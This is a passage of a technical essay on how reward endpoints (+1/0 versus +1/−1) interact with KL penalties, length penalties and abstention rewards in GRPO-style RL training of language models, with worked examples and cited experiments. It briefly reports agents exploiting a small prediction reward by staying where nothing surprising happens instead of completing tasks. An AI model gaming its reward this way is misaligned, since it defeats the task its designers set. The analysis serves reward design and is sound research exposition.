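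*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* proposes a penalty that avoids this trade-off. The penalty compares only the relative probabilities of correct answers under the policy and the reference model, so moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones is not penalized. The best policy is always correct and keeps the reference proportions among its correct answers, whatever the values of $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ and the reward gap.

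### A penalty in the loss

GRPO adds the KL penalty to its loss as a separate term. Its normalized advantages are the same under +1/0 and +1/−1, so $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ sets the same balance between the penalty and the reward under both. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so +1/−1 doubles the advantages. The penalty is then half as strong relative to the reward, as an entropy bonus would be, unless the designer doubles $\beta_{\text{KL}}$. Fontana and colleagues note that AdamW's invariance to reward scale fails once $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ is above zero, so AdamW can't restore the balance.

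Someone who overlooks this could easily attribute an improvement to the −1 when it came from a weaker KL penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with rewards of 1 and 0, using RLOO, which also centres rewards without dividing by their standard deviation. In both of their stable configurations, lower values of $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ gave higher accuracy. With $\beta_{\text{KL}} = 0.1$, switching to +1/−1 would give the same balance between reward and penalty as keeping the original rewards and lowering $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ to 0.05, so it would probably have raised accuracy too.

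The gradient of the penalty also depends on how the code estimates the KL divergence. The simplest estimate, K1, is the log ratio itself. K3 adds a correction that makes the estimate less noisy and never negative:

$$\text{K3}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}.$$

K1 and K3 both give the right KL value on average. But Shah and colleagues show that differentiating K1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds only noise. Differentiating K3, the usual choice in GRPO, gives the gradient of a different penalty, the KL divergence from the reference to the current policy at each token. The odds formula therefore describes the objective that designers usually write down, which GRPO code only approximates. The endpoints still don't matter, since neither estimate contains the correctness reward.

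### Pass rates under GRPO with a KL term

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives how GRPO with a separate KL term changes the pass rate on a single prompt. The analysis leaves out clipping and assumes very large groups. In each round, the previous round's policy determines the advantages, and training finds the optimal policy given those fixed advantages and the KL penalty.

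Each round is thus the ordinary problem again, with the advantages in place of the rewards. If the previous pass rate was $p_{n-1}$, the gap between the two advantages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_{n-1}}{p_{n-1}}}+\sqrt{\frac{p_{n-1}}{1-p_{n-1}}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}},$$

and putting this gap into the odds formula gives Mroueh's recursion:

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right).$$

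GRPO replaces the designer's reward gap with one of its own. This gap is 2 at a pass rate of one half and larger everywhere else. (Mroueh adds a small constant to the variance under the square root to keep the gap finite near 0 and 1. The endpoints change the effective size of that constant slightly.)

For a reference pass rate of 20 per cent and $\beta_{\text{KL}}=1$, the recursion gives pass rates of 75, 72 and 70 per cent in the first three rounds and settles at 68 per cent. This is close to the 65 per cent that the ordinary objective gives under +1/−1, because GRPO's gap there is about 2.1 and the +1/−1 gap is 2. For a reference pass rate of 50 per cent, the recursion gives 88, 96 and 99 per cent, then practically 100. The ordinary objective would stop at 73 per cent under +1/0 or 88 per cent under +1/−1.

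The pass rate climbs to 100 per cent only if we assume very large groups. In that case, the slope of GRPO's arcsine objective grows without limit as the pass rate approaches 1, and it grows faster than the slope of the penalty. For groups of eight, the objective's slope never exceeds $\sqrt7\approx2.65$, so the penalty's slope eventually matches it and the pass rate stops rising. Under the exact objective for groups of eight, this happens at about 62 per cent for the first prompt and 91 per cent for the second, again for any endpoints.

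Mroueh proves that if the recursion settles, it does so at a pass rate above the reference. But it may not settle. With $\beta_{\text{KL}}=5$ and a reference pass rate of 0.1 per cent, the pass rate jumps to 35 per cent, falls to 0.15 per cent and rises again to 14 per cent. Rare successes get very large advantages, so the next policy overshoots. The advantages then shrink, and the penalty pulls the policy back. Real training takes small steps and recomputes the advantages often, so such large swings are less likely.

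*Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies checkers that make mistakes, treats training as continuous instead of as a series of completed rounds. In its model, the penalty changes the pass rate at a speed of

$$\beta_{\text{KL}}\,p(1-p)\,(L_{\text{ref}}-L),$$

where $L$ and $L_{\text{ref}}$ are the log odds of a correct answer under the current and the reference model. The pull grows with the distance between them, and training settles where it balances the push from the rewards.

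To test the recursion, Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with $\beta_{\text{KL}}=0.1$. The average pass rate on the test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent. Pass rates hardly improved on prompts that the reference model never solved, as the theory predicts. But with this KL penalty, the recursion multiplies the odds by at least $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, in every round, so it predicts a pass rate of almost 100 per cent on every question that the reference model solved even once in Mroueh's 50 attempts. The measured pass rates moved towards the predicted ones but stopped short, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. The experiment supports the direction of the prediction, but the KL penalty probably did not limit the final pass rate.

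### A penalty in the reward

The other common approach is to subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages. Each response then has the reward $\tilde r=r-\beta_{\text{KL}}D$, which the code centres or standardizes. The endpoints matter again, even with group normalization, because the division scales correctness and KL by the same factor and leaves their relative weight unchanged.

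In an example group of four responses, two are correct and two are wrong, and $\beta_{\text{KL}}=0.1$. The second response has the largest log ratio relative to the reference, at 11.

| Response | Log ratio $D$ | Penalized reward, +1/0 | Advantage | Penalized reward, +1/−1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0.8 | +1.63 | 0.8 | +1.42 |
| Correct | 11 | −0.1 | −0.26 | −0.1 | +0.42 |
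| Wrong | 1 | −0.1 | −0.26 | −1.1 | −0.70 |
| Wrong | 5 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −1.5 | −1.14 |

Under +1/0, the second correct response gets a negative advantage, the same as the first wrong one, so training makes it less likely, whereas its advantage is positive under +1/−1. The penalties have a standard deviation of 0.39 in both cases, but that of the correctness rewards is 0.5 under +1/0 and 1 under +1/−1. If the penalty were in the loss, the advantages would be +1 for both correct responses and −1 for both wrong ones under either convention.

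Doubling $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ along with the reward gap removes the difference between the two reward schemes. With +1/−1 rewards and $\beta_{\text{KL}} = 0.2$, each penalized reward is $2(r-0.1D)-1$, where $r$ is the +1/0 reward. Group normalization cancels the factor of 2 and the −1, so the advantages match the +1/0 column exactly.

### When only the KL penalty varies

If all four responses are wrong, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of zero. With the penalty in the reward, their sums still differ, and after standardization the advantages are

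$$A_i=-\frac{D_i-\operatorname{mean}(D)}{\operatorname{std}(D)}.$$

Neither the endpoints nor $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ appears in the expression for the advantage. For the log ratios in the table, the advantages are +0.71, −1.60, +0.96 and −0.06. They are as large as those in a mixed group, but they contain no information about correctness. Making the penalty a thousand times smaller would not change them, apart from the effect of the constant in the denominator. The same problem arose with a prediction reward for Wang's household agents, whose coefficient cancelled when every attempt in a group failed.

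Training on such a group favours the responses most typical of the reference model, even if every response in the group is wrong. It may also favour short responses, because the log ratio is a sum over tokens and can grow larger in a long response. A filter that discards uniform groups would prevent this only if it used the checker's marks, since the penalized rewards are no longer uniform.

Without the division, each response in this group gets $-\beta_{\text{KL}}(D_i-\operatorname{mean}(D))$, so a small penalty has a small effect.

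### Does putting KL in the reward distort the objective?

Yao and colleagues argue that subtracting the penalty before group normalization changes what GRPO optimizes. In their Proposition 3.2, they compare this placement with the arcsine objective minus a separate KL penalty. Write $K$ for the KL divergence and $\tilde\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the penalized rewards. In a very large group with general endpoints, the expected update is

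$$\frac{(a-b)\,\nabla_\theta p-\beta_{\text{KL}}\,\nabla_\theta K}{\tilde\sigma}.$$

The division amplifies the KL gradient as well as the correctness gradient. A separate penalty would give the KL gradient weight $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ on every prompt. When the penalties vary little, $\tilde\sigma$ is close to $(a-b)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the weight of the KL gradient is roughly as follows.

| Pass rate | Weight of the KL gradient, +1/0 | Weight of the KL gradient, +1/−1 |
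|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.0\,\beta_{\text{KL}}$ | $1.0\,\beta_{\text{KL}}$ |
| 10% | $3.3\,\beta_{\text{KL}}$ | $1.7\,\beta_{\text{KL}}$ |
| 1% | $10.1\,\beta_{\text{KL}}$ | $5.0\,\beta_{\text{KL}}$ |

The penalty is therefore strongest on the prompts where the model most needs to change, and using +1/−1 halves it everywhere. The divisor also depends on the penalty itself. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, its square is

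$$\tilde\sigma^2=(a-b)^2p(1-p)-2\beta_{\text{KL}}(a-b)\operatorname{Cov}(c,D)+\beta_{\text{KL}}^2\operatorname{Var}(D).$$

Whether this counts as a distortion depends on the intended objective. For a single prompt, dividing by the positive number $\tilde\sigma$ doesn't change the update's direction, which is still towards higher expected reward minus KL, and the odds formula still gives the best policy. Across prompts, the division changes how much each one counts, as it does in GRPO without a penalty. Yao and colleagues show that the two placements have different objectives, but they don't show that the arcsine version is better.

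A more serious problem arises near the best policy. Cao and colleagues point out that at the optimum of the ordinary objective, the reward minus $\beta_{\text{KL}}D$ is the same for every response, because every other term in the Lagrange condition is constant. If the code only subtracts the group mean, all the advantages shrink to zero as the policy approaches this point, and training can settle there even on responses from an older model. If the code also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is approaching zero too, it scales the small remaining differences up to full-sized advantages, and the updates don't shrink.

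### Collapse and a counterexample

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters on about 12,000 mathematics problems. All three collapsed when the KL penalty was included in the reward before group normalization. The table shows the share of MATH-500 problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Training method | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without KL | 78.6% | 86.2% | 91.6% |
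| GRPO, KL in the loss | 77.1% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| GRPO, KL in the reward | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| FRPO | 85.3% | 92.9% | 96.1% |

The proposed method, FRPO, computes the usual GRPO advantage from the correctness rewards alone and then subtracts $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ times the sum of the log ratios from the current token to the end of the response. This penalizes an early token for the drift that follows it, which a separate penalty at each token does not do. The choice of endpoints has no effect in FRPO because the penalty is subtracted after the normalization. FRPO's lead does not hold in every comparison. On the 2024 AIME problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.1 per cent with FRPO and 46.5 per cent with KL in the loss.

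Putting the KL penalty in the reward can work well, despite these collapses. When Shah and colleagues compared placements with RLOO, K1 in the reward was stable and gave the best results. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, it beat K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions from outside the training domain. It is also the only one of the four configurations they studied whose gradient is correct on average when training is on-policy. In Dr. GRPO runs on responses from older versions of the model, training was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with no penalty.

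The most obvious difference between the two sets of results is the division by the group's standard deviation. Proposition 3.2 predicts that correctness and KL will be wrongly balanced, but that needn't lead to collapse. Uniform groups are a more plausible cause of collapse. Yao and colleagues used groups of five, so a prompt with a pass rate of 20 per cent gives a uniform group about a third of the time, and the update from each of those groups would come from KL alone, at full strength. The KL estimator could also be responsible. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every strength they tried, even without the division. The proposition uses K1, though, so this would explain the collapses only if the training code used K3.

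If uniform groups caused the collapses, switching to +1/−1 wouldn't have prevented them, because the endpoints cancel in those groups. The switch would only have reduced the penalty's influence in mixed groups.

### Which placement do current methods use?

The table gives the standard placement for each method and the effect of moving from +1/0 to +1/−1 without changing $\beta_{\text{KL}}$.

| Method | Where the KL penalty goes | Strength of the penalty relative to correctness |
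|---|---|---|
| GRPO | loss | unchanged |
| Dr. GRPO | loss | halved |
| PPO for human feedback | reward at each token | halved |
| RLOO | reward | halved |
| REINFORCE++ | reward | halved |
| FRPO | advantage, after group normalization | unchanged |

*Tulu 3* uses PPO with a reward of 10 for a correct answer, which makes a KL penalty in the reward a tenth as strong relative to correctness as it would be under +1/0. Standardizing the advantages over the batch doesn't restore the penalty's strength, because correctness and KL have already been added together. The same is true of REINFORCE++, but it divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch, so when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, their KL differences aren't scaled up as they would be if each group were normalized separately.

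Many recent methods have no KL penalty, so this interaction does not arise. Of the ten GRPO-style methods that Fontana and colleagues compare, five have no KL penalty, including DAPO. Four keep one, including the original GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and one uses an entropy-based penalty instead.

Libraries often support both placements of the penalty. According to Yao and colleagues, verl and AReaL can put it in the reward when a critic supplies the advantages. In ms-swift, the *REINFORCE++* documentation page says that `kl_in_reward` is false for GRPO and true for REINFORCE++. A separate setting controls reward scaling, which by default divides by the group's standard deviation. A user who turns on `kl_in_reward` and leaves the scaling at its default would therefore select the combination that collapsed in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

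## What changes when another reward is added to correctness?

Many training recipes add a second reward to correctness, such as one for short responses, a required format or fewer tool calls. The choice between +1/0 and +1/−1 then matters even under GRPO. Group normalization cancels scaling and shifting of the total reward, but changing the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1 affects only the correctness part. This doubles the gap between right and wrong answers and leaves the second reward unchanged, so the second reward counts for about half as much.

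### How much is a correct answer worth?

Let $u$ be the auxiliary reward of a response, including any weight the designer gives it. The total reward is

$$b+(a-b)\,\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]+u=b+(a-b)\left(\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]+\frac{u}{a-b}\right).$$

Group normalization removes the leading $b$ and the factor in front of the bracket, but the auxiliary reward inside the bracket is still divided by the reward gap. A length penalty of 0.5 therefore cancels half the gap between a correct and an incorrect answer under +1/0, and a quarter of it under +1/−1. The same rule applies to a KL cost subtracted from the reward. Any other method that centres or rescales the total reward can change the size of the update, but not the relative weight of correctness and the auxiliary reward.

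In an example group of four, two responses are correct, and one of those is long enough to get a penalty of 0.5.

| Response | Total, +1/0 | Advantage | Total, +1/−1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, penalized | 0.5 | +0.30 | 0.5 | +0.70 |
| Correct | 1 | +1.51 | 1 | +1.26 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.98 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.98 |

Both conventions favour the shorter correct response, but its advantage exceeds the longer one's by 1.21 under +1/0 and by only 0.56 under +1/−1. Doubling the penalty along with the reward gap removes this difference between the conventions. With +1/−1 and a penalty of 1, the totals are 0, 1, −1 and −1. Each is twice the corresponding +1/0 total minus 1, so GRPO computes the same advantages as under +1/0.

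### DAPO's penalty for long responses

*DAPO* combines +1/−1 rewards with a penalty that starts when a response $y$ passes 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480, where generation stops:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096}, & 16{,}384<|y|\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1, & |y|>20{,}480.\end{cases}$$

The table shows what happens if a designer copies this penalty into a recipe that uses +1/0.

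| Response | Penalty | Total, +1/−1 | Total, +1/0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 18,432 tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 20,480 tokens | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, 20,480 tokens | −1 | −2 | −1 |

A correct answer that takes the full 20,480 tokens scores no higher than a short wrong answer under +1/0, but one point higher under +1/−1.

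The choice between +1/0 and +1/−1 also determines how much extra accuracy justifies a longer response. Inside the penalty zone, each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.24. Those tokens therefore increase expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 12 percentage points under +1/−1, or more than 24 under +1/0.

DAPO's developers added their techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the penalty raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 38 to 41 per cent. All of those runs used +1/−1, so they can't show whether the penalty would help or hurt with +1/0.

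Later work has reused the penalty with different correctness rewards. *ReSPO* (2026) keeps +1/−1 and the maximum penalty of 1, but starts the penalty at 4,096 tokens. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trains a model to answer medical questions and grades each response against a list of criteria. One scheme scores each criterion +1, 0 or −1, and the other scores it 1 or 0. The average score can vary by 2 points under the first scheme and by 1 under the second, while the length penalty reaches −1 under both. The penalty is therefore stronger relative to the score under the second scheme, which could account for some of the difference in results between the two.

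*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) makes the conversion correctly. It trains agents to complete tasks within a stated budget of tokens, tool calls or steps, with a task reward of 1 or 0. It adapts DAPO's penalty by applying the map $x\mapsto(x+1)/2$ to the whole reward, which turns +1/−1 into 1/0 and halves the penalty. Because training uses Dr. GRPO, this rescaling also halves every advantage, but it preserves the relative weight of success and overspending.

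Two other objectives in the same study show how the effect of a fixed penalty can depend on the task reward. Both give 1 for success within the budget and 0 for failure within it, but Gate gives 0 for overspending and Gate-Neg gives −1. Under Gate, an agent that is going to fail anyway gains nothing by staying within the budget. Under Gate-Neg it avoids a penalty by doing so, and Gate-Neg generally produced the highest rate of compliance. If a designer switched the task reward to +1/−1 but left the overspending reward at −1, overspending would again score the same as failing, making Gate-Neg equivalent to Gate.

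### When should a model say "I don't know"?

A designer may also want to allow a third outcome, in which the model declines to answer. Let $c$ now stand for the reward for abstaining. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $b+(a-b)p$ from answering, so answering beats abstaining when

$$p>\frac{c-b}{a-b}.$$

| Correct / abstain / wrong | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
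| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0% |
| +1 / −1 / −1 | 0% |
| +1 / 0 / −1 | 50% |
| 1 / 0.5 / 0 | 50% |
| +1 / 0 / −3 | 75% |

When abstaining earns 0, +1/0 favors always guessing, while +1/−1 favors guessing only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The −1 has this effect only because abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer. If the checker marks "I don't know" as incorrect, +1/−1 encourages guessing just as much as +1/0 does.

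Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several such rewards with GRPO in *TruthRL*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. Correct answers always received +1 and wrong ones −1.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
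| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more often as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. Raising the abstention reward from −1 to 0 halved the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of correct answers by less than 4 percentage points. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with an abstention reward of 0 abstained 84.5 per cent of the time.

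Wei and colleagues recommend $c = 0$ because it gives the highest truthfulness score, which they define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score is the average of the +1/0/−1 reward, so it favours the model trained on that reward. If the score gave half a point for an abstention, the model trained with $c = 0.5$ would score higher, by roughly 52 to 49. The right value for $c$ depends on how much a wrong answer harms the people who use the model.

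GRPO applies the same threshold within each group. Suppose a group contains $n^+$ correct answers, $n^-$ wrong ones and some abstentions. An abstention scores above the group's mean, and so gets a positive advantage, when

$$\frac{n^+}{n^++n^-}<\frac{c-b}{a-b}.$$

Wei and colleagues say that a group with an abstention and at least one correct answer penalizes abstention. With +1/0/−1 rewards, this is true only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group of eight with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +0.71.

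*TIAR* (2026) objects that this threshold stays at one half however difficult the training questions are. It proposes an abstention reward that falls from +1 when every attempt at the question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. When half the attempts succeed, this reward and the expected reward for answering are both 0. The proposal therefore keeps the threshold at one half but strengthens the incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it.

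### A threshold that the model can cross

The accuracy in the formula changes as the model trains. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, where a correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned $-\lambda$. Before training, the model was right on 70.1 per cent of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty was $0.701/0.299$, or about 2.34. At lower penalties, the model kept answering, as expected.

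At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, answering earned more reward than abstaining only if accuracy was above 75 per cent. The model's accuracy started below that, so it should have abstained, but it still answered 94 per cent of the time. Within 40 steps its accuracy passed 75 per cent, and answering became the better choice. At four times the break-even penalty, the model needed an accuracy of 90 per cent. It reached only 80 and 77 per cent in two runs, and stopped answering within 80 steps in both.

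That last outcome is worse than the formula requires. The threshold applies to each problem separately, and a model with an average accuracy near 80 per cent probably solves some problems almost every time. The best policy would keep answering those. But once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO has no reward signal to reverse the habit. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) treats such collapse as a general danger of penalizing errors while letting the model abstain, and notes that several other groups have reported an "abstention trap" or vanishing gradients.

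A single penalty also sets only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a designer who wants models with different thresholds has to train each with its own penalty, as the earlier method Reinforced Hesitation does.

The third outcome can also score lower than a wrong answer. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for a response without an answer in the required box. A wrong answer therefore scores 2 less than a correct one and 1 more than a missing one. If the −1 were changed to 0 and the −2 kept, those gaps would become 1 and 2, so the model would have a stronger incentive to write any answer in the box than to get it right.

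### Correct answers with negative advantages

A large enough auxiliary penalty can make GRPO discourage a correct answer. Let $\bar u$ be the average auxiliary reward in the group and $\hat p$ the share of correct responses. A correct response lies $(a-b)(1-\hat p)+u-\bar u$ above the group's mean, so its advantage is negative when

$$\bar u-u>(a-b)(1-\hat p).$$

Doubling the reward gap doubles the shortfall a correct response can have before its advantage turns negative. In the group of four from the first example, the penalized correct response gets a negative advantage if its penalty exceeds 0.67 under +1/0 or 1.33 under +1/−1. DAPO's penalty never exceeds 1, so in that group it could make the advantage negative only under +1/0. A smaller shortfall is enough when nearly all responses in a group are correct. If seven of eight are correct, the advantage turns negative at a shortfall of just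 over 0.125 under +1/0 and just over 0.25 under +1/−1.

*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo et al., 2026) studies this problem in models that write mathematical proofs for the proof checker Lean. It argues that a correct proof gets a negative advantage exactly when the correct proofs have a lower average total reward than the whole group. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the problem is more common than it implies. For example, if two correct proofs have total rewards of 0.2 and 1 and two wrong proofs have 0, the correct proofs average 0.6 and the group averages 0.3, but the proof with 0.2 still gets a negative advantage.

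Their remedy uses the checker's mark to set the sign of the advantage and the auxiliary rewards to set its size. Within each group, they rescale each proof's auxiliary score to a number $S$ between 0 and 1. A correct proof gets the advantage $S$ and a wrong one gets $-(1-S)$. The −1 is essential here because the formula multiplies by the mark, so a mark of 0 would give every wrong proof an advantage of zero.

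Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter prover with three equally weighted rewards: +1 or −1 for correctness, a score between −1 and 1 for brevity, and another in the same range for avoiding repetition. Together, the brevity and repetition scores can vary by 4 points, twice the 2-point gap between the rewards for correctness and incorrectness. Each result averages ten runs.

| Training | MiniF2F pass rate | MathOlympiadBench, solved of 360 | Average tokens on MathOlympiadBench |
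|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8% | 61 | 28,693 |
| GRPO, all three rewards | 83.2% | 59 | 14,906 |
| Sign set by correctness | 85.3% | 62 | 15,632 |

Adding the auxiliary rewards to ordinary GRPO nearly halved the length of proofs on the harder benchmark but slightly reduced accuracy. The paper's method kept most of the reduction in length without the loss of accuracy. However, the training data also differed, because each method was trained on the mix of problems that suited it best. Hard problems made up 30 per cent of the mix for the paper's method and 20 per cent for both versions of GRPO.

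A negative advantage for a correct answer is sometimes appropriate. If the model solves a problem every time, a length penalty is meant to discourage the longest solutions. Yan and colleagues allow for this by returning to ordinary GRPO on problems with a high pass rate.

### When only the added reward varies

When a group's responses are all correct or all wrong, subtracting the group mean cancels the correctness reward, so the choice between +1/0 and +1/−1 has no effect. Group normalization then scales any differences in the auxiliary reward to unit standard deviation, just as it does with a KL penalty in the reward. If four responses are all wrong and one gets a length penalty, the three shorter responses have advantages of +0.58 and the long one has −1.73, whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.005, so training encourages short wrong answers.

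The prediction reward for Wang's household agents had this problem, and it had a large effect despite its small size. Even at its largest coefficient, it could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing a task. Yet the agents predicted their next observation almost perfectly and completed almost no tasks. They had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. Wang compares this to the old "dark room" puzzle of why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't shut itself away.

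DAPO avoids the problem by discarding any group in which the checker marks all the answers correct or all of them wrong, whatever their lengths. The drawback is that this removes the all-correct groups, where a length penalty could shorten the model's answers without risk of rewarding a wrong one.

Another solution is to give the bonus only to correct answers. With a bonus for short responses, for example, an all-wrong group then has equal total rewards and produces no update, while an all-correct group still trains the model to be brief.

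### Bonuses that cancel

Some auxiliary rewards have no effect under group normalization. If every correct response in a group gets the same bonus and every wrong response gets none, the bonus only raises the upper endpoint $a$. This leaves the advantages unchanged, because any two endpoints give the same advantages. The result holds even if the bonus differs between groups.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* that their bonus for correct responses leaves the advantages unchanged. They train models to answer questions about images and about altered versions of them, such as mirror images, which swap left and right. Each correct response to the original earns a bonus of 0.3 times the share of correct responses to the altered version. If three of four responses to the mirror image are correct, the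 bonus is 0.225, so the rewards for the original change from 1 and 0 to 1.225 and 0, with the same advantages.

The cancellation fails if another reward varies within the group. Liu, Li and colleagues also reward the model for following a format. When some responses follow it and others don't, the bonus widens the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1.225, which reduces the relative weight of the format reward. The cancellation also fails for tasks with graded answers, because the reward then has more than two values.

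Their experiments leave it unclear how much the bonus contributes. The average score over 13 benchmarks was 51.6 with no bonus, 52.9 with a bonus weight of 0.3, and 51.5 with a weight of 1. Most of these results come from single runs, so the differences could be noise.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose a method under which +1/0 and +1/−1 again give the same update, whatever other rewards the designer adds. They normalize each reward within the group before taking a weighted sum, instead of adding the rewards and normalizing the total. They then standardize the weighted sums over the batch. The correctness part is an ordinary GRPO advantage, which is the same for +1/0 and +1/−1.

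GDPO was designed to keep information that GRPO loses by adding rewards before normalizing them. Suppose a response earns 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within a length limit. In a group of two, GRPO gives totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the responses in the second pair differ in both correctness and length. GDPO gives the second pair advantages twice as large as the first pair's before it normalizes across the batch.

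Some of the information GRPO loses depends on which correctness values are used. Under +1/0, a correct response over the length limit and a wrong one within it both total 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Under +1/−1, their totals are 1 and 0, so the correct response gets the higher advantage. GDPO can also fail to separate them. If the group contains only these two responses and the rewards have equal weights, each response's normalized rewards sum to zero.

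Normalizing the rewards separately also changes what a weight means. For the group of four in the first example, the sums before the batch step are as follows.

| Response | Correctness part | Length part | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, penalized | +1 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
| Correct | +1 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Wrong | −1 | +0.58 | −0.42 |
| Wrong | −1 | +0.58 | −0.42 |

The penalized correct response now ranks below the wrong ones. Shrinking the penalty from 0.5 to 0.005 wouldn't help, because normalization removes its size. Only the weight matters, and it must be below 0.58 for that response to get a positive advantage. Matching the balance of ordinary GRPO in this group would require a weight of 0.43 for +1/0 or 0.22 for +1/−1. Other groups would need other values because the spread of each reward differs between groups. A GDPO weight therefore sets how strongly a reward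 counts whenever it varies within a group, and no longer sets how many points a short answer is worth relative to a correct one.

This is a partial improvement in uniform groups. The auxiliary reward still determines the whole update, but giving it a small weight now makes the update small, which doesn't happen under GRPO.

### How well does separate normalization work?

Liu, Dong and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. It followed the format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. The gains were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model.

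GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3 per cent accuracy with the smaller model but never learned the format. One plausible reason is that the format reward was at most a sixth of the range of the correctness reward. In groups whose responses were equally correct, the division would have scaled format differences up to a standard deviation of one. The amplification that ruined Wang's agents might have helped here, because following the format didn't conflict with the task.

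They then trained reasoning models on mathematics with two rewards, each 1 or 0, for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
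| Qwen3, 4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

On these hard problems, GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but shortening the responses left every trained model less accurate than it had been before training. The results were more mixed on easier benchmarks, where GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate than GDPO.

The same study indirectly tests the choice of endpoints by varying the weight of the length reward while keeping correctness at 1 or 0. Under GRPO, halving that weight has the same effect as keeping it at 1 and switching to +1/−1, because the two totals differ only by a factor of 2 and a shift. For the 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight changed the share of AIME responses over the limit by only 0.2 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, which corresponds to a reward gap of 4, such as +1/−3.

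This insensitivity probably arose because the length reward was easy to earn. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training curves, both methods reached a nearly full length score within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell. Once almost every response is within the limit, the length reward rarely varies, so changing its weight has little effect. With a reward that conflicts with correctness throughout training, like the one for abstaining, the choice of endpoints can matter more.

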